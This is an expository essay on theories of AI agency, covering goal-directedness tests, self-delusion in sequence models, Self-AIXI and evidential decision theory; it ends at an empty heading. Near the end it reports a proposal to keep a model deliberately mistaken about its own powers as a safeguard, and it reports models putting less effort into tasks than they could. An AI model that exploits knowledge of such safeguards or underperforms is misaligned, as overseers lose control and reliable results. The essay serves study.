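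In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned away and went to a different one. The device description scored much higher than the agent description when every agent hypothesis had a single fixed goal. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent description scored higher, by an even larger margin. The result therefore depends on which hypotheses the observer includes.

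This matters for the chess network that copies expert moves. "It tries to win but makes some mistakes" is short and predicts most of its moves, so the network will probably count as an agent. But "it plays what strong human players play" may predict them better. In the position where 70% of the experts make a losing capture, this second description gives the right odds, while the first treats the capture as an error. Orseau and colleagues would presumably class the second description as a device hypothesis, even though anyone using it has to think about what the experts were trying to do.

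*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes a related comparison for a given utility function (a rule for scoring outcomes). For each average score that some policy could reach, the method finds the most random policy that reaches it. It then checks how well the best-fitting of these policies predicts the system's behaviour. The result indicates how likely the system's score is to be an accident.

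### Would it act differently in a different world?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. The paper objects that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does. Their method might wrongly classify a rock as an agent if it happened to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, because it would be ideal for stopping the water. The rock doesn't meet the paper's definition because it would not adjust if the pipe were wider.

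Their simplest example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. It can go left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips on ice and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. Suppose an experimenter changes the set-up and gives the mouse enough trials to find out. If the cheese is now usually on the left, an agent will switch to going left. It will also switch if the cheese stays on the right but the mouse now slips three times in four, because slipping will probably carry it to the right. A mouse that goes right merely out of habit will keep going right in both cases.

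Whether a thermostat is an agent depends on what one counts as part of the system. Suppose someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still turn it on whenever the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built it differently. The thermostat together with the process that created it therefore adapts, and Kenton and colleagues count that larger system as an agent.

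They say the same about networks trained by RL. If someone reverses the controls of a game, a frozen network will generally keep pressing the buttons that used to work. If the controls had been reversed during training, the training process would have produced a different network. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the training process is an agent and that the trained network, in general, is not. Butlin also considers the training process, but concludes that the frozen network is an agent because of how it was made.

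The two chess networks show why the training process makes a difference. Suppose the rules change so that the player who is checkmated wins. Neither frozen network would adapt. Repeating the self-play training under the new rules would produce a network that plays to get checkmated, but repeating the copying procedure on the old records would produce the same copier as before. Engineers could get a different copier only if experts who knew the new rules played a new set of games. In the copier's case, the system that adapts therefore has to include the experts, which gives a fairly precise meaning to the complaint that the copier's aims belong to someone else.

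Unlike either chess network, a frozen language model with tools can adapt to a change because its input can describe that change. If the input includes a message that the "save" and "delete" commands have swapped places, a competent model will switch its use of them to match. It then seems to be an agent in that respect under Kenton and colleagues' definition, even without its training process. Whether it has learned anything by reading the message is a separate dispute.

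### Choosing a frame

Kenton and colleagues accept that their verdicts depend on which variables an observer includes in the causal model. In a common RL design, a "critic" estimates the reward from each action and an "actor" follows the critic's advice. A detailed model of this program shows two agents with different objectives, whereas a coarser model shows one agent pursuing reward.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues extend this point to agency in general. They argue that we can judge a system's agency only relative to a reference frame, a set of prior commitments about what to look for. They divide the conditions for agency that Barandiaran and others proposed in 2009 into four, and argue that each involves a choice.

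| Condition | What the observer has to choose |
|---|---|
| The system is a distinct individual | Where to draw the boundary, for example around a whole neural network or only its last layers |
| It is the source of its actions | Which causal variables to include |
| It has goals | Which goals to dismiss as trivial, since even a broken thermostat stuck at 20°C fits the goal of setting the room to 20°C |
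| It adapts | Which changes count, since a fixed policy responds to new inputs but always gives the same response to the same input |

The last row explains the trouble with Räz's switching machine, which also followed a fixed rule whose output depended on its history.

Abel and colleagues' examples don't fully support their claim that these choices are arbitrary. They present a philosophical argument, not a formal proof, and they leave open how to select a frame. In practice, the observer's purpose often determines which frame to use. Someone who wants to know how a coding assistant will handle a redesigned website should consider the frozen model and the software it runs in. Someone who wants to know how the next version will behave if the company changes the reward should also consider the training process. These two people may disagree about whether the system is an agent while agreeing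 on everything that will happen.

### Goals on the inside

Realists about agency think that successful prediction is not enough and that an agent must contain representations of its goals and of ways to achieve them. The philosopher Nicholas Shea, in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (2026), argues that realists have overlooked the need for some unity of purpose, which Dennett's approach includes automatically. An observer can infer a goal from behaviour only if the behaviour is reasonably coherent, but a system's internal representations need not be coherent at all. A system might represent two goals accurately and plan well for each, yet keep undoing with one action what it achieved with another.

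Shea gives the example of a man at a buffet who wants both food and the good opinion of his friends. If the relative importance of these goals changed from moment to moment, he would achieve neither. Shea therefore wants realists to look for mechanisms that keep the trade-offs between goals fairly stable. He thinks such coherence comes in degrees and that a system needs it more as its planning becomes more complex.

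A base model seems to do badly on this measure. It may represent the aims of both a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, but it doesn't have to weigh one against the other. Each character's lines may be coherent even though the model as a whole has no unity of purpose. Further training to play one assistant consistently, or a scaffold that stores a single plan, could supply some of that unity.

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe systems whose goals and plans are unusually easy to find. In these systems, which they call language agents, a language model works with files that list beliefs, desires, plans and observations in ordinary language. The surrounding program determines how the model uses each entry. Their main example is the simulated town that van Lier and Muñoz-Gil discussed. One character, Sam Moore, wakes up with the goal of running in a local election and spends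 the day asking people to vote for him.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that we can predict such systems much as we predict people, from what they believe and want. But an entry in a file headed "desires" is something like a desire only if it guides behaviour. One could test this by replacing Sam's political ambition with a wish to avoid attention and seeing whether his day changes. The language model may also have tendencies that aren't recorded in any file, such as a habit of agreeing with people. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast language agents with Gato, which they say has nothing like beliefs and desires. That seems too quick, because a network that is hard to interpret may still contain goals.

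Chai and Railton avoid drawing a single line between agents and everything else. They describe a system's agency as a profile across seven capacities:

- representing its surroundings, its own state and its options
- having goals and using its resources to pursue them
- estimating the value of each option
- choosing and starting an action
- planning sequences of actions and monitoring itself
- learning when outcomes differ from expectations
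- doing all this more or less independently

A sponge larva can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner can learn the layout of a room. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that both have some claim to agency, unlike a grain of sand carried by a current. In *Understanding artificial agency* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung also treats agency as having several dimensions.

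On this view, a system that can't learn has a lower agency profile but may still be an agent. In one passage, though, Chai and Railton come close to the interaction criterion. They say that a system shows it solves problems itself, rather than by chance or outside manipulation, partly by adjusting to feedback from its own actions.

### Testing language models for goal-directedness

Success at a task is poor evidence of how strongly a system pursues a goal, because a skilled system may succeed with little effort and a weak one may fail despite doing all it can. The same caution applies to the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, which is mainly a measure of capability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources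 and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average result, R₀ is what random choices would achieve, and R* is what the model would achieve if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks (the figures are invented). If random towers average 15 cm, the model's towers average 17 cm, and full use of its abilities would give 18 cm, the model scores 2/3.

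To estimate R*, Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately. In one test, a model had to determine the height of a single block from inaccurate measurements, which it could repeat any number of times. The researchers then simulated the towers it would build if it measured equally well during the larger task. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and built a poor tower anyway. Telling a model to "really go for it" narrowed the gap but did not close it.

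The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model. But Everitt and colleagues tested the models only on tasks with blocks, in March and April 2025, and newer models have since overtaken them. They also measured only how strongly a model pursued the goal in its prompt. A model whose training favoured short answers might have been pursuing brevity instead. Careless measuring also does not distinguish agents from imitators, since people sometimes measure carelessly and a good predictor of people would do the same.

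In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, find its way through grids shown to it in full as text. The model chose optimal moves less often as the grids got larger and more crowded. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not merely relying on familiar layouts.

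The researchers then added a key and a locked door. The model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

This doesn't show that a system is an imitator, though it could have come from imitating stories and games, where keys are usually worth having. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe an experiment in which RL agents showed a similar tendency. The agents had learned to open chests with keys in an environment where keys were scarce. When researchers moved them to one with few chests and many keys, they collected keys as well as opening chests. Evidently, a system can become attracted to things that are usually useful through its own trial and error.

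Arghal and colleagues also looked inside the model with probes, small programs trained to read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the model and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The model's activity contained more information about the layout before it wrote out its reasoning, and more about the next move afterwards. Its moves broadly agreed with this internal map. This is the kind of evidence a realist wants, although a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. A stronger test would alter the map inside the model and check whether its next move changed to match.

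### What behaviour leaves open

The main objection to judging by behaviour is that different internal processes can produce the same behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show that an observer may be unable to tell what an AI will do in new conditions, even if the AI has an internal model of cause and effect, always chooses the best action according to that model, and correctly predicts the results of its decisions in familiar conditions.

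Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. A succeeds in 60% of patients and B in 40%. Two patients in five have good blood pressure, and among them A always succeeds and B succeeds half the time. The AI then has to treat patients who all take a drug that gives them good blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that fit all the earlier observations equally well. In one, A will now succeed in 80% of patients and B in 20%. In the other, A will succeed in 40% and B in 80%. The models differ on patients who would otherwise have had poor blood pressure, because nobody has seen how they respond when it is good. The AI will choose A if it has learned the first model and B if it has learned the second, and we can't tell from its past behaviour which one it has learned.

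An observer can sometimes still rule out a choice, though not in this example. In the worst case, A fails for everyone in the unobserved 60%, so its success rate is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. In the best case, B succeeds for all of them, so its rate is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.8. The AI might therefore believe that B is better. But if 90% of the original patients had good blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the worst case for A would be 0.9 and the best case for B would be 0.55, so the observer could be certain that the AI would not choose B.

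This shows that a record of behaviour in familiar conditions may not reveal a system's present organisation. Agency could still depend on that organisation, since the two possible medical AIs already differ internally and would treat the new patients differently. An observer learns more by changing the environment, as Kenton and colleagues propose. Arghal and colleagues note that experimenters who can design environments freely could in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions that are unlikely to hold for language models.

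Even if a system's training history has no bearing on whether it is an agent, that history can still be useful evidence about what it believes and how it will behave. If the medical AI had learned from patients who took the second drug, we would have a much better idea of what it believes about them. If we know that a chess network learned by copying people, we should expect it to make human mistakes in positions nobody has tested.

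### Agency as something like life

There may be no single kind of organisation to look for. Cole Wyeth, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, suggests in *We are confused about agency* that agency resembles biological life. Living things share some principles, such as evolution, and the laws of thermodynamics limit them all, but they use many mechanisms. Wyeth thinks agency also takes various forms, which tend to solve common problems in similar ways. He doesn't expect an elegant, complete theory of agents with limited computing power.

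If he is right, learning from one's own interaction could be one way to become an agent without being what makes something an agent. Similarly, photosynthesis is one way for an organism to get energy, but mushrooms are alive without it.

Several commenters disagreed with Wyeth. One argued that the flaws in the current theory of rational agents point to a better theory, much as physicists before Einstein had useful equations but were still confused about space and time. Another pointed out that biologists before Darwin knew a lot about living things, yet lacked concepts they needed to understand life. Wyeth answered that our understanding of agency is probably more formal and unified than biology was in 1800, though he admitted he didn't know enough of the history to be sure.

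Defenders of the interaction criterion can also take some encouragement from Darwin. Natural selection is a historical process that turned out to be central to explaining life, so learning might turn out to be equally central to explaining agency. But explaining how living things arise is different from deciding whether something is alive. A biologist can watch an unknown microbe feed and divide, and conclude that it is alive before she knows anything about its ancestors.

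## Are a model's own actions evidence?

Predicting an action and taking it differ in what a system should conclude from the fact that the action occurred, and this difference can be stated exactly in mathematics. Someone watching an expert can learn from the expert's choice before seeing how it turns out, because the expert may know something the observer doesn't, but someone who makes a guess learns nothing from having guessed.

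A sequence model run in a loop easily treats its own actions as evidence about the world. During training, every action in its input came from someone else. In use, its own actions enter the input in the same form, and nothing in an ordinary sequence model makes it process them differently. *Shaking the foundations*, by Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind, calls this error self-delusion.

### Watching a choice and making one

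Ortega and his colleagues explain the error with a game. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A sequence model trains on records of many such games, which include the expert's choice and the result but not what the expert knew.

The model predicts the expert well. Before the expert chooses, the model gives each box a probability of one half. Once the expert opens box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize with certainty. When the model chooses instead, it has no information about the prize, so it samples a box at random. That choice becomes part of its input, where it looks just like an expert's choice. The model therefore predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it sampled, although the true probability is one half.

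Conditioning on an action means updating on the news that the action occurred. An intervention is an action that the system sets itself, which cuts the link between the action and whatever would normally have caused it. The usual notation for an intervention is do(a). If θ is the hidden fact, a the action and o the result, the two rules for updating beliefs are

conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

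intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The sign ∝ means that the right-hand sides must be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The rules differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the demonstrator would take this action if θ were true. That factor is evidence for a spectator, but a system that chose the action without knowing θ has to drop it. Both rules count the result of the action, so a system that intervenes can still learn a great deal from what happens next.

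The paper points to a parallel in the brain. According to one hypothesis, the motor system sends the sensory system a copy of each command, so that a person doesn't mistake the effects of her own movements for outside events. This may be why people can't tickle themselves.

### How a wrong choice confirms itself

In the prize-or-frog game, opening a box reveals where the prize is. When results are noisier, the error can persist however much feedback the model gets. In an invented example, one box always has a 60% chance of giving a prize and the other a 40% chance. The demonstrator knew which was better and chose it 90% of the time. A model trained on the demonstrator's records picks box 1 and gets no prize.

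| | Counts its own choice as evidence | Does not count it |
|---|---|---|
| Odds that box 1 is better | 0.9 × 0.4 to 0.1 × 0.6, or 6 to 1 | 0.4 to 0.6, or 2 to 3 |
| Probability that box 1 is better | 86% | 40% |
| Chance of picking box 1 again | 0.86 × 0.9 + 0.14 × 0.1 = 79% | 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42% |

In the middle column, the model's confidence in box 1 rises from 50% to 86% after it picks the box and gets nothing. Picking the box multiplies the odds on box 1 by 9, and getting nothing divides them by only 1.5. If the model picks box 1 and gets nothing again, the odds rise to 36 to 1, or 97%.

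Suppose box 2 is better, but the model has become nearly certain that box 1 is and now picks box 1 in 90% of rounds. In natural log-odds, the payoffs supply on average about 0.08 units of evidence per round for box 2, while the model's own choices supply about 1.76 for box 1, more than twenty times as much. The model can therefore keep playing the worse box indefinitely while its confidence grows. Its first few picks, which are close to coin tosses, largely determine which box it gets stuck on. A model that doesn't treat its own choices as evidence gets only the 0.08 units per round from the payoffs, so it gradually finds the better box and then picks it 90% of the time, as the demonstrator did.

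A spectator who saw the demonstrator pick box 1 and get nothing should be 86% confident. But the model applies this correct rule about demonstrators to a choice that no demonstrator made. A larger network or more records of the same kind would only help it learn that rule more precisely.

*Shaking the foundations* reports a similar test with five slot-machine arms. The best arm paid 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the expert pulled the best arm with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1. Each rule was tested in three runs of twenty rounds. When the model's own pulls counted as evidence, two of the three runs settled on a wrong arm. In one of them, the model pulled the same poor arm in 19 of the 20 rounds, although only five of those pulls paid. Under this rule, pulling an arm multiplies the odds that it is the best, relative to any other arm, by six. A failure divides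 those odds by three, so each failed pull still doubles them. Under the intervention rule, all three runs ended with the model pulling the best arm almost every time. Three runs are only an illustration, but the doubling follows from the probabilities and would occur in any run.

### When the difference matters

Conditioning on a model's own actions gives the same predictions as treating them as interventions if the model can see everything that guided the demonstrator. A model that imitates chess players from the current position can see the whole board, so it draws no false conclusion from its own last move. A model that imitates them from the list of moves is more likely to be misled, because it can take its own blunder as evidence that the players are weak.

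The difference also shrinks when later observations quickly reveal the hidden fact. *Shaking the foundations* notes that this happens in many tasks, because a rich enough observation effectively identifies the task. The successful demonstration that Gato receives at the start of a task probably helps in the same way.

Whether a model's choice is evidence also depends on the order of causes. In the box games, someone placed the prize before anyone chose a box. If choosing a box caused the prize to be in it, the model would be right to infer the prize's location from its own choice. Fiction works much like this. When a base model writes that the butler was in the pantry, no earlier fact can make the sentence wrong, so later sentences should treat it as settled.

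The same habit causes errors when it carries over to questions of fact. The paper gives the example of a hypothetical fast-food chatbot that guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer replies that the menu has tacos, and the chatbot agrees. When asked again what is on the menu, the chatbot says cheeseburgers, because it treats its earlier guess as information about the restaurant. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that guesses that someone called Maxwell wrote a research paper, then builds on the guess as if it had looked him up. Both papers suggest that self-delusion contributes to such errors in language models, but neither measures how much.

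Ortega and his colleagues propose a remedy called counterfactual teaching. During training, the model predicts what the expert would do, samples an action of its own and takes it. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, then reveals what they would have done, and the training penalty depends on the probability the model gave to that answer. In the example with two boxes, the expert still tends to recommend box 2 after the model has picked box 1, so the model learns that its own pick isn't evidence about the hidden fact. The method needs an expert who can respond to the model's choices as it makes them. A fixed record generally can't replace the expert, because it doesn't show what would have followed a different choice. Researchers also disagree about how much causal knowledge a model can still get from recorded data.

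### Expecting to play badly

Douglas and colleagues identify a second failure, predictor-policy incoherence, in which a model chooses its present action as if a less capable agent would choose its later ones. This differs from self-delusion, in which a model forms false beliefs about a hidden fact.

The problem has been demonstrated in Decision Transformers, sequence models that learn from records labelled with their outcomes. To use one, an engineer puts the desired outcome, such as a win, at the start of the input. The model then samples actions that are common in winning records, which are not always the actions most likely to produce a win.

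In one of their examples, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. The best plan is to play three diamonds. But suppose a model learns from records of players who chose at random. Only a quarter of the players who started with a diamond went on to play two more and win, while half of those who started with a heart won. Two thirds of the winning records therefore start with a heart, and a model made to generate a winning game will start with a heart two thirds of the time.

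The model would have played the diamond opening perfectly. After one diamond, the only way to win is to play two more, so the model would play them. Its low estimate of the opening comes from players who opened with a diamond and then lost. A strong climber would make a similar mistake if she avoided a route because most people who start it turn back. Lowering the sampling temperature, which helped the chess-copying models of Zhang and colleagues, reduces the win rate here. With ordinary sampling the model wins two thirds of its games, but at a temperature near zero it always starts with a heart and wins half.

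### Retraining on what actually happened

Douglas and colleagues say both failures can be repaired by letting the model act, recording the results and training it again on those records. The repair works differently in each case.

To correct self-delusion, the model needs to see the true results of its own choices. If it plays the prize-or-frog game by guessing, half of its records end with a frog. A model trained on these records learns that opening a box leads to a prize half the time, which is correct for a player who is guessing. The experimenter has to place the prize again for each game, but doesn't have to tell the model where it was. *Shaking the foundations* warns that retraining a language model on its own text will only confirm its delusions. Such text contains claims with no response from the world, while the game records show what was in each box the model opened.

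Correcting predictor-policy incoherence also requires training that favours successful actions. In the card game, the engineer keeps only the winning records, retrains the model on them and repeats the process. The first model starts with a diamond one third of the time. Since it always wins after a diamond and wins half the time after a heart, its wins split evenly between the two openings. The next model therefore starts with a diamond half the time, and later models do so 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9 of the time. Douglas and colleagues prove that such a process converges on an optimal policy if there are finitely many situations and actions, the reward is all or nothing, and the first policy gives every action some chance. Butlin found that the training of base models lacks this selection by results, but much reinforcement learning after pretraining supplies it.

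The experiments used small networks and simple games. In the padlock game, a player flips one of 15 switches per turn until all 15 match a secret code. Ten digits of the code stayed the same from game to game and five changed. The experts in the records knew the whole code, so they never needed more than 15 moves. The model could learn the ten fixed digits but not the other five.

Experts flip a switch only when it is in the wrong position, so in their games the last flip always opens the lock. A model trained on these games will expect the same even when it flips switches by guesswork. In a smaller version with three unknown digits, flipping each switch once tries only four of the eight possible combinations, yet the model would be almost certain that the last flip would open the lock. Douglas and colleagues measured this overconfidence by how far the model's predictions differed from the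 true probabilities, on a scale where zero means no difference. After they retrained the model on its own attempts, the figure fell from 1.39 to 0.18.

Retraining the model on its own experience hardly changed its accuracy at finding the code, which rose from 16.3% to 17.1%. The main effect was to make its predictions less overconfident. Almost all of its skill came from other players' expert records, since a model trained only on random play reached about 0.05%.

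In the other experiment, a model trained on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe had to continue records of winning games against an opponent who moved at random. With a win worth 1 and a draw worth 0.5, its average score as first player rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds of retraining on its own games. Its score as second player rose from 0.62 to 0.68, although it had moved first in all the new games. But the measure of incoherence, which compares the model's moves with and without the instruction to win, did not fall steadily. For the first player, it fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. This doesn't refute the theory, which predicts a decline only in the long run. The higher scores support the theory only weakly, because almost any sensible way of practising against a random opponent should raise them.

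Douglas and colleagues also suggest that a developer might deliberately keep these flaws as a safeguard, by choosing training data that leaves a powerful model mistaken about what it can control or do. They say that further training on the model's actions would remove this safeguard. That would make it risky to rely on for any model that someone might later want to improve.

### An agent that only continues patterns

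If self-delusion is what goes wrong when a predictor acts, then a predictor without it might count as an agent. Ortega (2026) argues for this in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, a technical report from the company Daios that aims to show that purposeful behaviour doesn't have to come from maximising a reward.

His idealised agent considers every computer program that could generate a whole history, including both the actions and the world's responses. Each program starts with a weight that is larger the shorter the program is, for example 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. After t rounds, the weight is

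w(p | history) ∝ w(p) × p(o₁ | a₁) × … × p(oₜ | everything before oₜ)

The product includes the probability that program p assigned to each observation but not the probabilities it assigned to the agent's actions, so only observations change the weights. To act, the agent draws a program at random according to the weights and does what that program would do next.

This rule avoids self-delusion but creates another problem. Two programs may predict every observation equally well and still prescribe different actions. Since the agent's own actions don't count as evidence, it gets evidence for one program over the other only if the world responds in a way that one of them predicted better. In the two-box example, the demonstrator's habits connected the hidden fact with the right choice, but an arbitrary program needn't contain such a connection.

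In Ortega's solution, the world, rather than the model, sometimes supplies the action. This is like a worksheet where a coin toss decides whether the teacher fills in each answer or leaves it blank. The student works out each answer before finding out whether the teacher will fill it in. The teacher's answers are observations, so they count as evidence, and the right answer for a blank is whatever the teacher would have written.

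Ortega proves that the agent's total expected error over an unlimited number of blanks is finite. If the teacher always gives the same answer in the same circumstances, the expected number of wrong answers is at most

r × log(1/w)

where w is the starting weight of a program that describes the teacher, and r is the highest odds of a blank rather than a written answer. If that program is 100 bits long and half the answers are blank, the agent should make no more than about 69 mistakes in total. If nine answers in ten are blank, the limit rises to about 624, because the agent sees fewer of the teacher's answers for each one it must give.

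The proof requires the coin toss to be independent of the teacher's answer, given what the agent has already seen. If the teacher leaves only the hard questions blank, good predictions of the written answers may not carry over to the blanks. The same may happen if the agent can tell in advance that a blank is coming, since it could then learn to predict the teacher's written answers without learning what to write itself. Real systems often could tell, for instance when a prompt gives several worked examples and then asks for an answer. The teacher must also follow a rule that a computer could carry out, although no computer could run the ideal agent. Ortega adds that any agent a computer could run would fail in some interaction that a computer could generate.

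The teacher's rule may be to apologise when that is polite, to obey a written constitution or to choose whatever earns the most reward. The agent can learn any of these, so maximising reward is just one possible rule among many. Ortega concludes that agency is a matter of inferring how the world responds to one's actions, and that purposeful behaviour can follow from this without a reward. He does not claim that his agent earns the best possible reward or that it is safe.

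The theorem supports part of this conclusion, because it shows that a system can learn to act well by continuing patterns if it follows a rule that treats its own actions as choices. Whether such a system is an agent depends on the definition of agency, which the theorem doesn't provide. The agent learns what to write in the blanks from the teacher's answers, and the proof doesn't use what happens after the agent fills in a blank itself. Butlin denied that a network trained to copy an RL chess player is an agent, and he might well say the same of a student who perfectly copies a reward-maximising teacher. Ortega could reply that his agent at least updates on the results of its own actions, while the chess network is frozen and never does.

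### Agents that predict themselves

Ortega contrasts his agent with AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000. AIXI also weights programs by length, but its programs describe only the environment. Each takes the history and an action as input and returns probabilities for the next observation and reward. AIXI plans ahead and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Since none of its programs predicts its actions, an action can't change their weights until the environment responds. AIXI therefore follows the intervention rule without a special instruction.

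*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues) defines a variant called Self-AIXI that also learns about itself. It keeps one set of weights over possible environments and another over policies it might be following. Its observations update the first set and its actions update the second. It then takes the action that would be best if it went on to behave as it predicts it will. At first it may predict that it will play poorly. As it sees itself choose better actions, it predicts that it will play better in future, and this changes which actions are worth taking now. This addresses the mistake in the card game, where the model judged an opening by other people's later moves.

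Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI comes to perform as well as AIXI under certain assumptions, including that the policy it actually follows is among those it considers. They also tested practical approximations of both agents, and the one that predicted itself did better in three environments and equally well in two. Self-AIXI shows that a system can learn from its own actions without self-delusion, as long as it treats them as evidence about itself and not about where the prize is.

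*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) removes this separation. Its agents assign weights to "universes", each describing both the agent and its environment. When an agent acts, it reweights each universe in proportion to the probability that universe gave to the action. That probability is the factor P(a | θ) that *Shaking the foundations* removes.

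They restore it because an environment may contain similar agents. Developers may run many copies of one model, and separate systems may arrive at the same solution to a problem. The standard example is the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the agent takes the other's choice as fixed, defecting is always better. But if it thinks there is a 90% chance that the other will choose as it does, the expected value of cooperating is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and that of defecting is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4.

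Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news, which here means cooperating. Causal decision theory counts only what the action would bring about, so it recommends defecting. Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential theory because it offers ways to reach cooperation and because it suits current foundation models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. The second reason makes the theory convenient but doesn't show that it is correct, since the same feature of these models produces self-delusion in the box games.

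They also offer a more principled argument. One short program can describe two similar agents more briefly than two unrelated ones, so an agent that favours short programs will start with some expectation that others resemble it, without anyone having to build that in. The agent's predictions can become accurate only if the universes it considers include the true one, with the agent itself in it, and this is hard to arrange. Meulemans and colleagues report that the behaviour of Joint AIXI, a related design by Cole Wyeth and Hutter, falls outside its own hypotheses, and that it fails to learn from certain hostile sequences. Their own mathematical construction avoids the problem, but it too is an ideal and not a usable program.

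### Experiments on cooperation

Some of the same researchers have since produced cooperation between trained networks, but it is doubtful that evidential reasoning caused it. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained sequence models to play the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds at a time. Each model played half its games against another learning model and half against a simple program whose chance of cooperating depended only on the previous round. The models had to work out from the moves which kind of opponent they faced.

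Models trained in this way came to cooperate with each other. When Weis and colleagues told the models who the opponent was, or trained them only against another learner, they ended up defecting. In their proposed explanation, playing against varied opponents teaches a model to adapt during a game. Another model can exploit this by making cooperation only just worthwhile for the adapting model while keeping the larger share for itself. When two models try this on each other, each pushes the other towards cooperating. Weis and colleagues tested these steps separately and found the predicted behaviour at each.

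One of their two training methods drew on the theory of Meulemans and colleagues and used a model that predicts both actions and observations. The other was a standard form of RL with no such model, and it also led to cooperation. The models defected when they were given their opponent's identity, which also fits badly with an explanation based on similarity. A model that cooperates because the other player is like it should cooperate more readily when it is given the information that its opponent is another learner. A direct test would compare two agents that were identical except that only one used its own actions as evidence about its opponent.

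### When an action is evidence

An action is evidence about a hidden fact if that fact, or one of its causes, influenced the action. The location of the better box influenced the demonstrator's choice but not the model's, which came from a random draw. The same program produces both twins' choices, so each choice can be evidence about the other.

Suppose two copies of a language model sample their answers with separate random numbers. A copy can learn about the other's answer from its own only if it is unsure about the program they both run. If it knows that it cooperates exactly half the time, drawing "cooperate" gives it no information about what the other copy will draw. But if it thinks its chance of cooperating is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, drawing "cooperate" makes 90% nine times as likely as 10%. The probability that the other copy cooperates then rises from 50% to 0.9 × 0.9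 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%.

A causal decision theorist can accept all of this. She can agree that her cooperating is evidence that her twin cooperated too, and still deny that this was a reason to cooperate, since her choice didn't affect the twin's. The decision theories differ on how to choose, whereas self-delusion is a mistake about what to believe after choosing.

The model with two boxes makes that mistake because it considers only one explanation of its choices, that someone who knew the better box made them. We can add the hypothesis that box 2 is better but whoever is choosing picks box 1 nine times in ten anyway. When the model is stuck on box 1, this hypothesis explains the choices as well as "box 1 is better" does, so only the payoffs distinguish the two. The payoffs favour the new hypothesis by 0.08 units of evidence per round, and the model eventually concludes that box 2 is better.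 A model can therefore safely count its own actions as evidence if its hypotheses include the truth about how it chooses.

But a correct belief isn't enough to make an imitator choose well. Under the new hypothesis, the chooser picks box 1 nine times in ten, so a model that acts by continuing the pattern will keep picking box 1 even though it correctly predicts that box 2 would give more reward. The kind of agent Meulemans and colleagues describe would switch, because it chooses by expected reward. Ortega's imitator would switch if it had learned from others that one should take the better box.

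The intervention rule requires less of a system than the evidential rule, because the system doesn't have to know how its own choices came about. A system that follows it will still find the better box in the box games. But when the environment contains copies of the system, it loses information, because it ignores what its choices reveal about the copies until it sees how they act. If a language model negotiates the price of a used car with a copy of itself, its own offer may be evidence about the copy's next offer, but its guess about the car's mileage is not evidence of the actual mileage.

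## Can recorded data teach what interaction teaches?

The arguments for the interaction criterion have mostly concerned whether a system's behaviour is its own, but another concerns knowledge. Someone who only watches the world can learn that two things go together, but to find out whether one causes the other, they have to change something and see what happens. An agent needs to know what its actions will cause. If that knowledge comes only from acting, no amount of training on text can supply it.

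### What correlations leave open

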